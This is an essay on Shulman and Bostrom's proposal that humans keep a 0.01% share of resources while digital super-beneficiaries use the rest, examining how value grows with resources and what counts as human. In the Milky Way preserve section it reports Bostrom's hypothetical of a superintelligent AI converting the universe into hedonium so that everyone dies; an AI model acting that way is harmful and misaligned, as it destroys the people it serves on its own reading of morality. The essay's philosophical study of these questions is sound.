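# Human ambitions without limit: which are satisfied by flourishing digital minds, and which require more for humans

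## The proposal that humans keep a small share

Artificial intelligence may one day let people build digital minds, which run on computers, and some of these minds may have lives that go well or badly for them. Humans would then have to decide how much of the world's resources such minds should get. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggest that humans could keep a small share, 0.01% in their example, and do very well on it while digital minds use the rest. This proposal looks attractive if most of what people want would take few resources by the standards of a very rich future. Some people, though, want as much of something as can exist, and it is less clear what the proposal offers them.

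### Digital minds and super-beneficiaries

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have experiences, desires or interests that matter morally. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 experts, count only computer systems capable of subjective experience. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether a system with those traits feels anything. The difference matters because the appeal of the small-share proposal rests on the well-being of the digital minds. Most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed doubted that a computer system without experience could have any well-being. If they are right, systems that feel nothing would add no well-being, however capable or numerous they were.

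Shiller calls digital minds "for now, largely hypothetical". The median expert in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 90% chance that they are possible in principle and a 50% chance that someone will create one by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already take the idea seriously.

Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) states the assumption in more detail: conscious experience depends on having the right computational structures and processes, which silicon can run as well as neurons can. On this view, an upload, a digital mind that copies the functional structure of a particular human brain, would be conscious if the copy were faithful enough. Philosophers who think consciousness depends on biology reject the assumption. For them, the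 small-share proposal fails because it gives nearly everything to things that cannot benefit.

The proposal also depends on a claim about efficiency. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". It would get far more well-being than a human from the same energy and materials. The term replaces the older and ruder "utility monster", from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he imagined beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. He meant them as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require that everyone else make the sacrifice. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could eventually build such a being, and they list nine ways it might happen.

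Copying is the simplest of these. Anyone with the hardware can duplicate software exactly and at once, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in centuries. But this may not be a gain in efficiency. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, seems right to point out that a larger population may produce more well-being in total without producing more per unit of resources. Easy copying explains how digital minds could come to use 99.99% of everything, but some other route has to explain why they would use it better than humans.

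Cost of living is an obvious difference between humans and digital minds. A digital mind needs no food or housing, and it does not fall ill or age. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would support 120 months of life instead of one. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Mathers fairly objects that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would be cheap to sustain, beyond the long fall in the price of computing.

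Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that a digital mind with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than a human. It would then experience thousands of years in one calendar year, and they hold that the experienced years should be counted. Up to a point, doubling the hardware nearly doubles the speed, so a digital mind could keep using wealth to gain more life long after a human had run out of useful things to buy.

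The most speculative route is to engineer well-being directly. Pleasure and pain evolved in humans because they promoted reproduction, but people also evolved to get bored and to grow used to good conditions, which limits their pleasure. A designer could remove these limits, and might also reach pleasures that no human brain can produce. The argument for this is that human ancestors had more to lose than to gain in any one moment. A few moments in a fire can permanently end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating improves them nearly as much per second, so natural selection would have favoured making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineered minds need not inherit this imbalance. Mathers is sceptical that the greatest possible pleasure differs in intensity from one conscious mind to another, and wonders whether a mind that never tires of a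 pleasure would get stuck on it.

A similar argument applies if well-being has little to do with pleasure. If well-being is having one's preferences satisfied, a designer could build minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as Shulman and Bostrom's example of a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. If it consists in goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might have more of those too. The case for super-beneficiaries is meant to hold even if any one of these arguments fails, and it mostly does, though it depends heavily on the resources a mind needs to live. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey were mostly sceptical that super-beneficiaries would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. This is only weak evidence against Shulman and Bostrom, because they are discussing mature technology and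 the survey defined a super-beneficiary differently, as a mind with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, regardless of the resources needed to run it.

### Three policies

Total utilitarianism gives the harshest answer to what humans would owe super-beneficiaries if they came to exist. It holds that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. For example, ten billion people with five units of well-being each have a total of fifty billion units, while twenty billion people with three units each have sixty billion. A total utilitarian therefore prefers the more crowded world, although everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the other. Shulman and Bostrom say that, by the same rule, humans ought to hand over everything to super-beneficiaries and perish once humans are no longer useful.

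Other moral views face some of the same problem. If a state pays every citizen the same basic income, and digital citizens multiply quickly, the payment could fall below what a human needs to live. Mathers replies that a state may pay more to those who need more, as many states do for disabled people, without discriminating unfairly. His reply resolves the basic income problem but does less to address the general worry that beings with very strong claims to resources could leave humans with very little.

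Shulman and Bostrom's way out is to compare three policies:

- **A:** humans get 100% of resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get 100% of resources.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%.

They estimate that C is about 99.99% as good as B from a total utilitarian perspective. From "an ordinary human perspective", they write, C "may also be 90+% as desirable" as A, given the astronomical wealth that digital minds would make possible.

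The 99.99% figure is close to arithmetic. If super-beneficiaries' well-being grows in proportion to the resources they receive, taking away one ten-thousandth of those resources reduces their well-being by one ten-thousandth. This assumes that digital minds have good lives, but a fifth of the experts who answered Caviola and Saad's question on the point expected the collective welfare of digital minds to be negative ten years after the first one. The 90% figure is a judgement, which Shulman and Bostrom qualify with a "may" and a condition. They do not spell out their reasoning, which presumably relies on the idea that a small fraction of very large resources can satisfy most ordinary wants almost completely.

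Even a small share could be very large. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives his estimate that the matter and energy within reach of a spacefaring civilisation could support about 10<sup>58</sup> human lives emulated on computers. A 0.01% share could support about 10<sup>54</sup>. Biological humans would need far more resources, so the same share would support fewer of them, but it could still make every living person far richer than anyone is today.

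The case for C is strongest before anyone knows who will end up in control. If a coin toss decided between A and B, Shulman and Bostrom estimate that an ordinary human could expect about half of what A would bring, and a total utilitarian about half of what B would bring. Both would do much better with a guarantee of C. Shulman and Bostrom also favor C because it hedges against moral error and respects people's different values. They add that total utilitarians do not mind where or when well-being occurs, so their portion could lie mostly in distant galaxies and the far future, out of everyone else's way. They also tentatively suggest minimum shares for humanity, some far larger than 0.01%. In their view, a shared future is easy to describe but hard to keep stable, because the stronger party might later take the weaker party's portion.

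### The Milky Way preserve

Bostrom had suggested a version of the idea in *Superintelligence*. He imagined people telling a superintelligent AI to do whatever is morally right, and supposed that this meant producing the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die. As a compromise, Bostrom proposed letting the AI convert everything except "a small preserve, say the Milky Way", where humans and other animals could live and develop for billions of years. That would still leave "a hundred billion galaxies devoted to the maximization of pleasure". He wrote that he would be inclined to prefer this to total conversion.

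One galaxy in a hundred billion is one ten-millionth of the share that policy C allows humans. The beneficiaries also differ. Bostrom elsewhere describes hedonium as digital minds in states of euphoria, from which the AI has removed every mental faculty that pleasure does not need. The super-beneficiaries in the 2020 proposal could have friends and projects. Someone who cares only about pleasure might be equally happy with either proposal, but someone who wants minds to flourish in a fuller sense has much more reason to accept the 2020 one.

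Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objected to the preserve from the utilitarian side. Whoever sets it aside changes only what happens in the Milky Way, he argued, so the hundred billion other galaxies are irrelevant to whether the choice is right. The cost might be 10<sup>45</sup> very happy beings, given up for the sake of 10<sup>24</sup> who merely thrive. To call this a tiny fractional loss is, he suggested, like excusing a murder on the ground that seven billion other people are still alive. (He added that he shares the preference for the preserve, and might even fall for the argument from fractions himself.)

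The same complaint applies to policy C, and it limits what the 99.99% figure can show. A total utilitarian who could simply choose B would do so, because one ten-thousandth of an astronomical amount of well-being is still astronomical. The fraction matters to a utilitarian who cannot be sure of getting B and must decide how much of it to give up for a safe agreement. For that utilitarian, C is an excellent option because it gives up so small a share.

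### The people whom "ordinary" leaves out

The proposal also leaves a gap on the human side, because Shulman and Bostrom's 90% figure is for an *ordinary* human perspective. Bostrom and Shulman's list of what advanced AI could give people shows what they mean: perfect health, extreme longevity, great happiness, sharper minds and physical riches. A person who wants these things for herself and her family may well have nearly all of them under C.

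The objection is that some humans want to maximise something, and a small share never comes close to satisfying them. For example, a man might want there to be as many human lives as possible. If the number of lives grows in proportion to resources, C gives him 0.01% of what A would, and greater total wealth does not raise that percentage. He would prefer the coin toss to a guarantee of C, because the toss is worth 5,000 times as much to him, so the 90% estimate does not cover him.

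As it stands, the objection proves too much because it also applies to total utilitarians. They are humans whose ambition is as unlimited as that of the man who wants human lives, yet C gives them 99.99% of what they want to maximise. Separating two features that total utilitarianism combines helps explain why he and they fare so differently under C.

A view is *aggregative* if it judges an outcome by combining the goods in it, typically by adding them up. A health minister who ranks hospitals by the total years of life they add takes an aggregative view. Here, an ambition is *impartial* if it counts a good equally whatever kind of being has it. Someone's ambition to relieve pain is impartial if they would care as much about a digital mind's agony as about equally bad agony in a human.

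A person's ambition can have one of these features without the other. The man who wants as many human lives as possible adds things up, but he counts only humans. A woman who wants every mind, human or digital, to have a decent life, and does not care how many minds there are, is impartial without adding anything up. Total utilitarians do both, and their impartiality lets them accept policy C with so little loss, because the resources that humans give up still produce the good they want.

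Whether an ambition with no upper limit conflicts with the small-share proposal depends on whether the resources must go to humans, or whether it is enough that someone uses them for a good that digital minds can have too. Suppose a person wants mathematicians to prove as many theorems as possible. If theorems from digital mathematicians would please her just as much, policy C may give her nearly everything she hoped for, but if the theorems have to be the work of humans, she may lose almost all of it.

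## How value grows with resources, and when a small share is enough

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that having 0.01% of resources might be 90% as good for humans as having all of them. This depends on how much humans would gain from the other 99.99%. Humans who accept the small share give up nearly everything if each extra galaxy is worth as much as the last, but very little if a few solar systems already supply most of what a person could want. A value function makes this precise by giving, for each amount of resources, the value of the best outcome they could produce.

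### Bounded and unbounded value

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) sorts moral views by how value grows with resources. A view is bounded if there is a fixed amount of value that no possible world could exceed, and unbounded otherwise. On a linear view, which is unbounded, value grows in proportion to resources, so twice the resources can produce twice the value. On a view with diminishing returns, each additional unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Such a view may be bounded or unbounded. The square root of a number, for example, grows more and more slowly as the number increases, but it eventually passes any limit.

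On a linear view, the value of each parcel of resources doesn't depend on the rest. A planet of happy people adds the same amount whether it is the only one or one of a trillion. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilisation from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value possible. However, MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures* that a classical utilitarian might try to produce an infinite amount of value, starting with the most promising methods. Extra resources would then go to less and less promising methods, so returns would diminish even though the utilitarian's values are linear.

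Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "easygoing" if it ranks a wide range of futures close to the best feasible one, and "fussy" if it ranks only a narrow range that high. They conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy. This claim and the 90% figure can both be true, even though the essay also uses 90% of the best feasible value as its threshold for a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking how good the world would be according to a moral theory, and they allow that a future could fall far short even if everyone got most of what they wanted for themselves. An "ordinary human perspective" is presumably closer to what people want for themselves.

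### What 0.01% keeps

Suppose that value grows as resources raised to some power *a*. A share *s* of total resources *R* then keeps (*sR*)<sup>*a*</sup> / *R*<sup>*a*</sup> = *s*<sup>*a*</sup> of the maximum value. A share of 0.0001 keeps 0.01% if value is linear in resources (*a* = 1) and 1% if value grows as their square root (*a* = 1/2). The same share keeps at least 90% only if *a* is no greater than ln 0.9 / ln 0.0001, or about 0.011. With an exponent that small, doubling total resources would add only 0.8% to total value.

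The result doesn't depend on the total *R*, so for any value function of this form, the astronomical wealth that Shulman and Bostrom appeal to makes no difference to the percentage that humans keep.

If value is logarithmic, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, so a small share loses some value but can keep most of it. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts of power. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) gives a range of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> for the number of stars that humanity could reach. If there are 10<sup>20</sup>, all like the Sun, they put out about 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> watts, which is 33.3 tenfold increases above today's use. A 0.01% share is four tenfold steps lower, or 29.3 above today. If today's level counts as zero value, the share keeps 29.3/33.3 of the value, or about 88%.

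The number of stars makes little difference to the result, which would be 87% with 10<sup>18</sup> stars and 89% with the 10<sup>22</sup> that Moorhouse and MacAskill use. The choice of zero point, the level of resources treated as worth nothing, matters much more. The 88% figure sets zero at today's level, so it is a fraction of the possible *improvement* on today. Counting from 100 watts, roughly what one human body uses, gives 91%. If a civilisation has achieved nothing until it commands a galaxy of a hundred billion Suns, the figure is only 56%. We can't use the logarithm to decide which zero point is right, because it has no natural zero and falls without limit as resources shrink towards nothing.

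With a function that has a ceiling, a small share can keep more of the value than with any of these. For example, let value be *R*/(*R* + *K*), which rises towards 1 and reaches one half when resources equal *K*. If *K* is a thousand times humanity's present power use, the human share is still about 10<sup>26</sup> times larger than *K*, and humans lose almost nothing. But if *K* is as large as the output of all 10<sup>20</sup> stars, humans keep only 0.02% of the value. To keep 90%, *K* must be no more than about a ninth of the share.

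| How value grows with resources | Value kept with a 0.01% share |
|---|---|
| In proportion (linear) | 0.01% |
| As the square root | 1% |
| As the fourth root | 10% |
| As the power 0.1 | 40% |
| As the power 0.011 | 90% |
| As the logarithm, counting from today's power use | 88% |
| Towards a ceiling, half reached at 1,000 times today's power use | nearly 100% |
| Towards a ceiling, half reached at the output of all 10<sup>20</sup> stars | 0.02% |

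Diminishing returns alone are therefore not enough to support the small-share proposal. A person whose ambition has square-root value gets less from each extra star, but still loses 99% of what she could have had. A small share is enough for her only if her returns diminish extremely fast, or if the value she can get has a ceiling that is low compared with what the share can buy.

### Resource-satiable values

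Bostrom and colleagues call values "resource-satiable" if a small fraction of a very rich economy could satisfy them almost completely. One of their examples is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive, along with excellent healthcare and entertainment. To pay the income with 5% of world output, the economy of 2017 would have to grow 50 to 75 times larger, which takes about six doublings. To pay it with 0.01%, the economy would have to grow 25,000 to 37,500 times larger, which takes about fifteen. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and fifteen doublings at that pace would take about five centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, argues that the economy could double every year or even every month once human-level brain emulations exist. Fifteen doublings is still a far smaller increase than the 10<sup>33</sup>-fold one in the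 star calculation.

Because some values are satiable, they propose a principle called "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small positive quantity. It recommends satisfying a wide range of resource-satiable values once this takes only a tiny fraction of total resources. They imagine a social planner who cares mostly about cheap meat for people and only slightly about animals. In a poor economy she permits factory farming. In a rich enough one she restricts it, because even her slight concern for animals now outweighs the cost. If she did not care about animals at all, no amount of wealth would change her policy. In a very rich world, then, it may matter little whether a powerful actor gives away 0.1% or 10% of its resources, as long as it gives something.

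In the small-share proposal, humans would receive this generosity. The principle gives a good reason to make sure that they get *something*, but 0.1% is about as good as 10% only for satiable values, since for a linear ambition 10% is a hundred times better.

Bostrom and colleagues add that the value must face no direct opposition and must compete with more popular values only for resources. A wish to preserve an old language probably meets both conditions, since few people would mind its survival if it took no resources from their own goals. A wish that everyone follow one religion fails because other people would resist it even if it used no resources.

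### When a ceiling is not enough

A ceiling may also be no help if a person counts goods across the whole universe. The universe is very large and may be infinite, so Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely contains a vast number of alien civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and a smooth value function is almost straight over such a small change. Similarly, money is worth less to people as they get richer, but a millionaire values her next pound almost exactly as much as the one after it. A person who wants there to be a great many happy lives *somewhere* may therefore treat the value of the lives humanity can add as linear, even though their wish has a ceiling.

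She could avoid this by caring only about the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can prefer one option even when another offers a better chance of the universe reaching any given level of goodness. That seems a serious problem for a theory of what makes the universe good, but less of a problem for ordinary wants. A mother wants her own children to be healthy, not to increase the total amount of health in the universe, so the existence of healthy aliens does nothing to satisfy her.

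How everyone else's resources are used can also matter. Suppose a view counts good and bad things separately, with a ceiling on the value of the good and an equal limit on the disvalue of the bad. Suppose also that one happy solar system gets more than halfway to the ceiling. By symmetry, one solar system of misery gets more than halfway to the lower limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if a civilisation spread across 10<sup>22</sup> stars put one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources to bad use, it would lose more than half of the achievable value. Someone with this view might get every good thing she wants from the 0.01% and still reject the proposal, because she cares whether any of the digital minds using the rest are suffering.

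The view could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, which would make its standard easier to meet. But then a future would count as excellent if it contained a million galaxies of misery, enough happiness elsewhere to cancel the misery exactly, and one pleasant solar system. The essay calls this implausible, which seems right. So a small share is enough for a person who wants only a limited amount for herself, but she can still care what happens in the other 99.99%.

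### Is one human life satiable?

The case for a low ceiling has so far relied on wants like income and healthcare. Mathers contrasts the 90% figure with Bostrom's own paper ​*Astronomical Waste* (2003), which suggests that an advanced civilisation might have invented resource-intensive ways for humans to reach very high well-being. He does not accuse Bostrom of contradicting himself, because the claims in both papers are tentative.

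Some evidence suggests that human experience could get much better than it usually is. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Dostoevsky, who said that one might give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But this is evidence about how high well-being can go, while Mathers's objection depends on how many resources it takes to get there, and Dostoevsky's brain needed no extra resources to produce those seconds of bliss.

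The size of the share also counts against the objection. A 0.01% share of 10<sup>20</sup> stars is 10<sup>16</sup> stars, or more than a million for each of the eight billion people now alive. The share would fall well short only if each person still had a great deal to gain after using up a million stars. A technology that needed the resources of a present-day national economy would not create such a shortfall.

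Uploading offers a more promising way to use that much. An uploaded human could share in the nearly proportional gains that digital minds get from running faster, at least until speeds approached the limits of technology. But one mind would struggle to use a star's full output. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If an upload needed the same power, and running a million times faster took a million times as much, it would need 20 megawatts, and the Sun could power about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> such uploads. The nearly proportional gains from speed would probably end long before the human share ran out.

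Living longer is different, because an upload that stored energy for use after the stars burned out could extend its life roughly in proportion to the energy it had. Bostrom's estimate that reachable resources could support 10<sup>58</sup> emulated lives implies about 10<sup>48</sup> lifetimes for each person now alive if humans kept everything, and about 10<sup>44</sup> if they kept 0.01%. Someone who values every extra year equally must consider the smaller share 10,000 times less valuable. Most people would probably care little about the difference, since both figures are far beyond anything they could plan for or remember, but that is a guess about psychology.

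A person might also use her resources to enlarge her own mind. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether well-being grows faster or more slowly than the resources a mind needs as it gets bigger. If it grows faster, someone who could keep expanding would have a use for every star she could get, and the suggestion in *Astronomical Waste* would be right. But they also warn that radical changes to a human mind could destroy personal identity or other things people value about being human. A person who wants a very good life while remaining herself may therefore reach a limit that more resources can't remove. For most purposes, one human life seems to need only limited resources. The main exceptions are people who want as many years, or as large a mind, as possible.

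### Ambitions about relative position

Some ambitions fail at 0.01% because they depend on what share of resources humans control, not on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a man wants humans to be the dominant species, meaning that they control more than half of all resources. A 51% share would satisfy him completely, but 0.01% gives him nothing, even in a richer world. If total resources grow a trillionfold, humans become a trillion times richer but still control one part in ten thousand. A man with the linear ambition to see as many human lives as possible would at least get a trillion times as many lives.

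Shulman and Bostrom call the pleasure people take in relative status, or in power over others, "structurally scarce". Even if more wealth gives everyone a larger house, only one person can have the largest house on the street. Such ambitions also face direct opposition if digital minds want to be dominant too, because one side can then succeed only if the other fails, however much there is to share. Extreme forms of these ambitions may be uncommon. Bostrom and colleagues think that most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten people's lives.

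Whether a small share is enough also depends on whom a person compares herself with. A woman who wants to be the richest human alive is competing only for wealth within the human share, so the wealth of digital minds need not bother her. If she wants to be the richest *being* alive, the proposal probably rules that out.

It also matters whether humans are supposed to be first in resources or in political authority, since they could have one without the other. Bostrom and colleagues describe a voting system in which anyone who creates a new voter, digital or biological, must split their own voting power with it. Digital minds could not outvote humans simply by copying themselves, so humans might keep a large part of the vote while owning 0.01% of everything. This could satisfy someone who wants humans to have the final say in law. It is less likely to satisfy someone who wants humans to be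 able to enforce their decisions, because digital minds would own nearly all the means of enforcement.

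## What an ambition counts: all minds, humans, or living things

An ambition's scope is the set of beings or things whose good it counts. Total utilitarianism counts every mind that can fare well or badly, whether human, animal or digital. Someone who wants life to spread through the galaxy may count mindless life, such as forests and bacteria, but leave out digital minds because they are not biological. Someone else may count only humans.

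Which beings an ambition counts is independent of how value grows with resources. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, total utilitarianism implies that any quantity of value is attainable "as long as you have enough happy people". This is true whoever those people are. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, lets the reader take "people" to mean only humans or a much larger class of beings that matter morally. The meaning can stay open in an argument about how much the future matters, but it has to be settled in one about how to divide resources between humans and digital minds.

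### Four combinations

An ambition can be satiable or linear, and it can be impartial or species-centred, which gives four combinations.

| | Impartial | Species-centred |
|---|---|---|
| **Satiable** | Somebody should discover the basic laws of nature | Every human now alive should have a long and healthy life |
| **Linear** | There should be as much happiness as possible | There should be as many human lives as possible |

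A physicist who wants somebody, human or digital, to discover the basic laws of nature needs only one success, which digital minds could achieve even if humans kept no resources. A doctor who wants every living human to be healthy needs some resources to go to humans, but 0.01% would be plenty. The total utilitarian and the man who wants as many human lives as possible both have linear ambitions, but under policy C the utilitarian loses almost nothing, while the man loses nearly everything.

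Only his ambition clearly conflicts with a small human share. No number of human lives is enough for him, and nothing digital minds do with their own share helps satisfy his ambition. He could accept policy C if he would settle for a trillion human lives or came to count digital lives as well.

The other ambitions can still go unmet in particular cases. For example, someone with an impartial ambition may oppose policy C because she expects digital minds to suffer. But giving humans more would further her ambition only if humans treated those minds better.

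An ambition can also exclude digital minds incidentally. Suppose a midwife wants there to be as many healthy pregnancies as possible, in any species. She has nothing against digital minds, but giving them 99.99% of resources would not advance her ambition because they cannot get pregnant. Someone who wants as much biological life as possible is in a similar position, but policy A doesn't guarantee what he wants either, since humans who kept everything might clear the forests or upload themselves.

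### What "human" can mean

The man who wants as many human lives as possible has to decide what counts as a human. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word means in debates about extinction, gives a dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings taken together, and a scientific definition of a human as any member of the genus *Homo*, which would include Neanderthals. The philosopher Émile Torres, in an excerpt posted as *Emile P Torres on ethics of human* (2023), observes that most people mean *Homo sapiens*, while scholars sometimes also include whatever descendants we might have. Under that wider definition, our species could disappear forever without human extinction.

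The difference matters for an ambition that extends over billions of years. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) expects "human lives" to lose relevance over long enough periods, perhaps because natural selection will have turned our descendants into something else, so the paper counts "human-life-equivalents" instead. An ambition for *Homo sapiens* specifically may require stopping human evolution.

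People who want there to be more humans could have at least five things in mind:

- members of the biological species;
- descendants of the people alive today;
- minds that think and feel much as humans do;
- participants in human culture;
- beings with bodies of flesh.

Nearly everyone alive today fits all five descriptions, so nobody has had to choose between them. Future beings may fit some and not others.

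| Is it human by... | Upload of a living person | Digital mind raised in a human family | Gene-edited descendant with an unfamiliar psychology | Alien with human-like feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species? | No | No | Doubtful | No |
| Descent? | Arguably | Only by adoption | Yes | No |
| Psychology? | Yes | Depends on its design | No | Yes |
| Culture? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Only if it joins in |
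| Flesh? | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it is biological |

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) describes how engineers might make an upload. They could preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices, scan them, map the neurons and their connections, and run the network on a computer. The upload would have no cells or genes, so it would not belong to any biological species, though it could live in virtual reality or control a robot body. At first it would think and feel just as the original person did.

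Descent is harder to judge. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person can survive as an emulation, much as a patient survives a coma. If they are right, an upload of Mary is still Mary, and she has human parents. But uploading her then only extends her life, so someone who wants more human lives does not gain another one. If the upload is a new person, he does gain another life, but that life began in a laboratory.

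The digital mind raised in a family has no human ancestors, and its designers could have given it any psychology. It might still speak the family's language, laugh at their jokes and mourn their dead. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that we would probably owe more moral consideration to AIs with human-grade minds than to human strangers. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people may favour those who are closely involved in their communities, they may favour some digital advisers and assistants over humans on the other side of the world.

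Defining "human" by participation in human culture could therefore include large numbers of digital minds more easily than the other definitions. A family would only have to raise one digital mind, because its owner could then copy it a billion times, and every copy would remember the same childhood. Someone who values participation in human culture might accept all billion copies as human, or might feel that the criterion was flawed.

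The gene-edited descendant is the reverse case. If it could no longer have children with unedited humans, many biologists would call it a new species, but it would be as much our descendant as anyone else. Someone who counts humans by descent must welcome a galaxy full of such creatures, even if they feel no love, grief or curiosity. Some people would welcome it, just as a person can care about the family line without expecting to like the great-grandchildren, while others would realize that they had never cared about descent itself.

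Some people may think that a life counts if its psychology is like ours. They should be just as pleased if aliens with human-like feelings fill the galaxies and humans stay at home as they would be if humans did the spreading. If the alien outcome would disappoint them, they also want the lives to have some connection with us, through ancestry or a shared history.

These choices determine how many of the super-beneficiaries in policy C a person can count as human. If being human requires flesh or membership of the species, none of them count. If it requires taking part in human culture, all of them might. If it requires a human-like psychology, the answer depends on why they are so efficient. A mind that is efficient because it needs few resources to run could be very like ours, but not one that never gets bored or wants only that fourteen stars exist. Someone who cares about human psychology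 therefore has a reason to want digital minds to resemble humans even when this makes them less efficient, while a total utilitarian would regard the lost efficiency as waste.

### Equal moral status

Leaving uploads out of a count of humans may look like prejudice. Bostrom (2001) called "carbon-chauvinism" objectionable on the same grounds as racism in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*. Bostrom and Yudkowsky later stated two principles about moral status. A being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are wrong for its own sake, as is true of a person but not of a rock.

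Under the principle of *substrate non-discrimination*, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons. Under the principle of *ontogeny non-discrimination*, the same is true of two such beings that differ only in how they came to exist. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other baby.

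If the principles are true, species, flesh and descent cannot by themselves give one of two otherwise identical minds a higher status, so torturing an upload is as wrong as torturing a human who would feel the same pain. But the principles do not imply that a computer can be conscious, and they apply only to minds that function the same way and have the same experiences. They therefore leave open the status of the gene-edited descendant, and of any super-beneficiary whose mind works very differently from ours.

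Bostrom and Shulman mention two possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren thinks relationships can raise a being's status, as they do for pets and human babies. On her view, a simple digital pet that a family loves might have a higher status than an identical program that nobody knows. Shelly Kagan gives a severely cognitively disabled human a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced the human could easily have produced someone with typical abilities.

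Even without exceptions, the principles concern moral status and do not settle what a person may care about. Parents have special duties to their own child that they would not have to another child exactly like it, yet they can accept that both children have the same status. A man who spends his life trying to increase the number of Welsh speakers need not think that people who speak only Spanish matter less. A person could also want as many biological humans as possible while accepting that uploads are their moral equals. Equal status would limit how that person could pursue this goal. For example, it would be wrong to delete uploads to make room for babies if it would be wrong to kill humans for the same purpose. Whether the person could justifiably claim most of the universe for this project is a further question about partiality.

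The principles are a greater challenge to someone who thinks a world with more biological humans is *better*, not just more to his taste. He has to explain why a biological life adds value when a digital life that feels exactly the same adds none. He could reply that moral status is about how to treat beings who exist, while his view is about which beings to create. Bostrom's 2001 principles also distinguish actual from potential beings, and give existing persons' interests priority in decisions about whom to create. The reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the two lives differ in value.

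### How many lives the human share holds

Bostrom and colleagues compare the estimate of 10<sup>58</sup> digital lives with an estimate that the same resources could support about 10<sup>35</sup> biological human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe.

*How big is the cosmic endowment* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the assumptions behind both figures. For biological humans, Bostrom assumes that one star in ten has a planet that people could live on, perhaps after altering it. Each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, and each person lives for a century, which makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives per planet. The 10<sup>20</sup> reachable stars would have 10<sup>19</sup> such planets, enough for 10<sup>35</sup> lives. For digital minds, Bostrom imagines surrounding stars with solar collectors and using the energy for computing, which would allow about 10<sup>85</sup> operations.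 Emulating a human brain for 100 subjective years takes about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, so this would be enough for 10<sup>58</sup> lives.

Under policy C, a man who counts only biological lives gets 10<sup>31</sup> of them. That is about 10<sup>20</sup> times the number of humans who have ever lived, but 0.01% of the number he would get under policy A.

Suppose he decides that uploads are human too. The same 0.01% share can now support 10<sup>54</sup> human lives, 10<sup>19</sup> times as many as *all* the resources could support in biological form. But the maximum number of human lives that all the resources could support has also risen, from 10<sup>35</sup> to 10<sup>58</sup>, so he still gets 0.01% of what is possible. If he values each life equally, he should still prefer a coin toss for everything to a guarantee of the small share, even if he is delighted to get so many more lives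 than he once thought possible.

The gap between the biological and digital figures is very uncertain. Bostrom notes that rotating space habitats could add many orders of magnitude to the biological total. Newberry calls both of his figures extremely conservative and warns against treating their ratio as a general rule for how many digital lives could replace one biological life. He bases both estimates on energy. The biological estimate supposes that people could live on all starlight as efficiently as 11 billion people live on the sunlight that reaches Earth. The digital estimate uses only 1% of starlight and allows 20 watts per mind.

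| Lives counted | With all resources | With a 0.01% share |
|---|---|---|
| Biological (Bostrom and colleagues) | 10<sup>35</sup> | 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Digital (Bostrom and colleagues) | 10<sup>58</sup> | 10<sup>54</sup> |
| Biological (Newberry) | 10<sup>45</sup> | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Digital (Newberry) | 10<sup>54</sup> | 10<sup>50</sup> |

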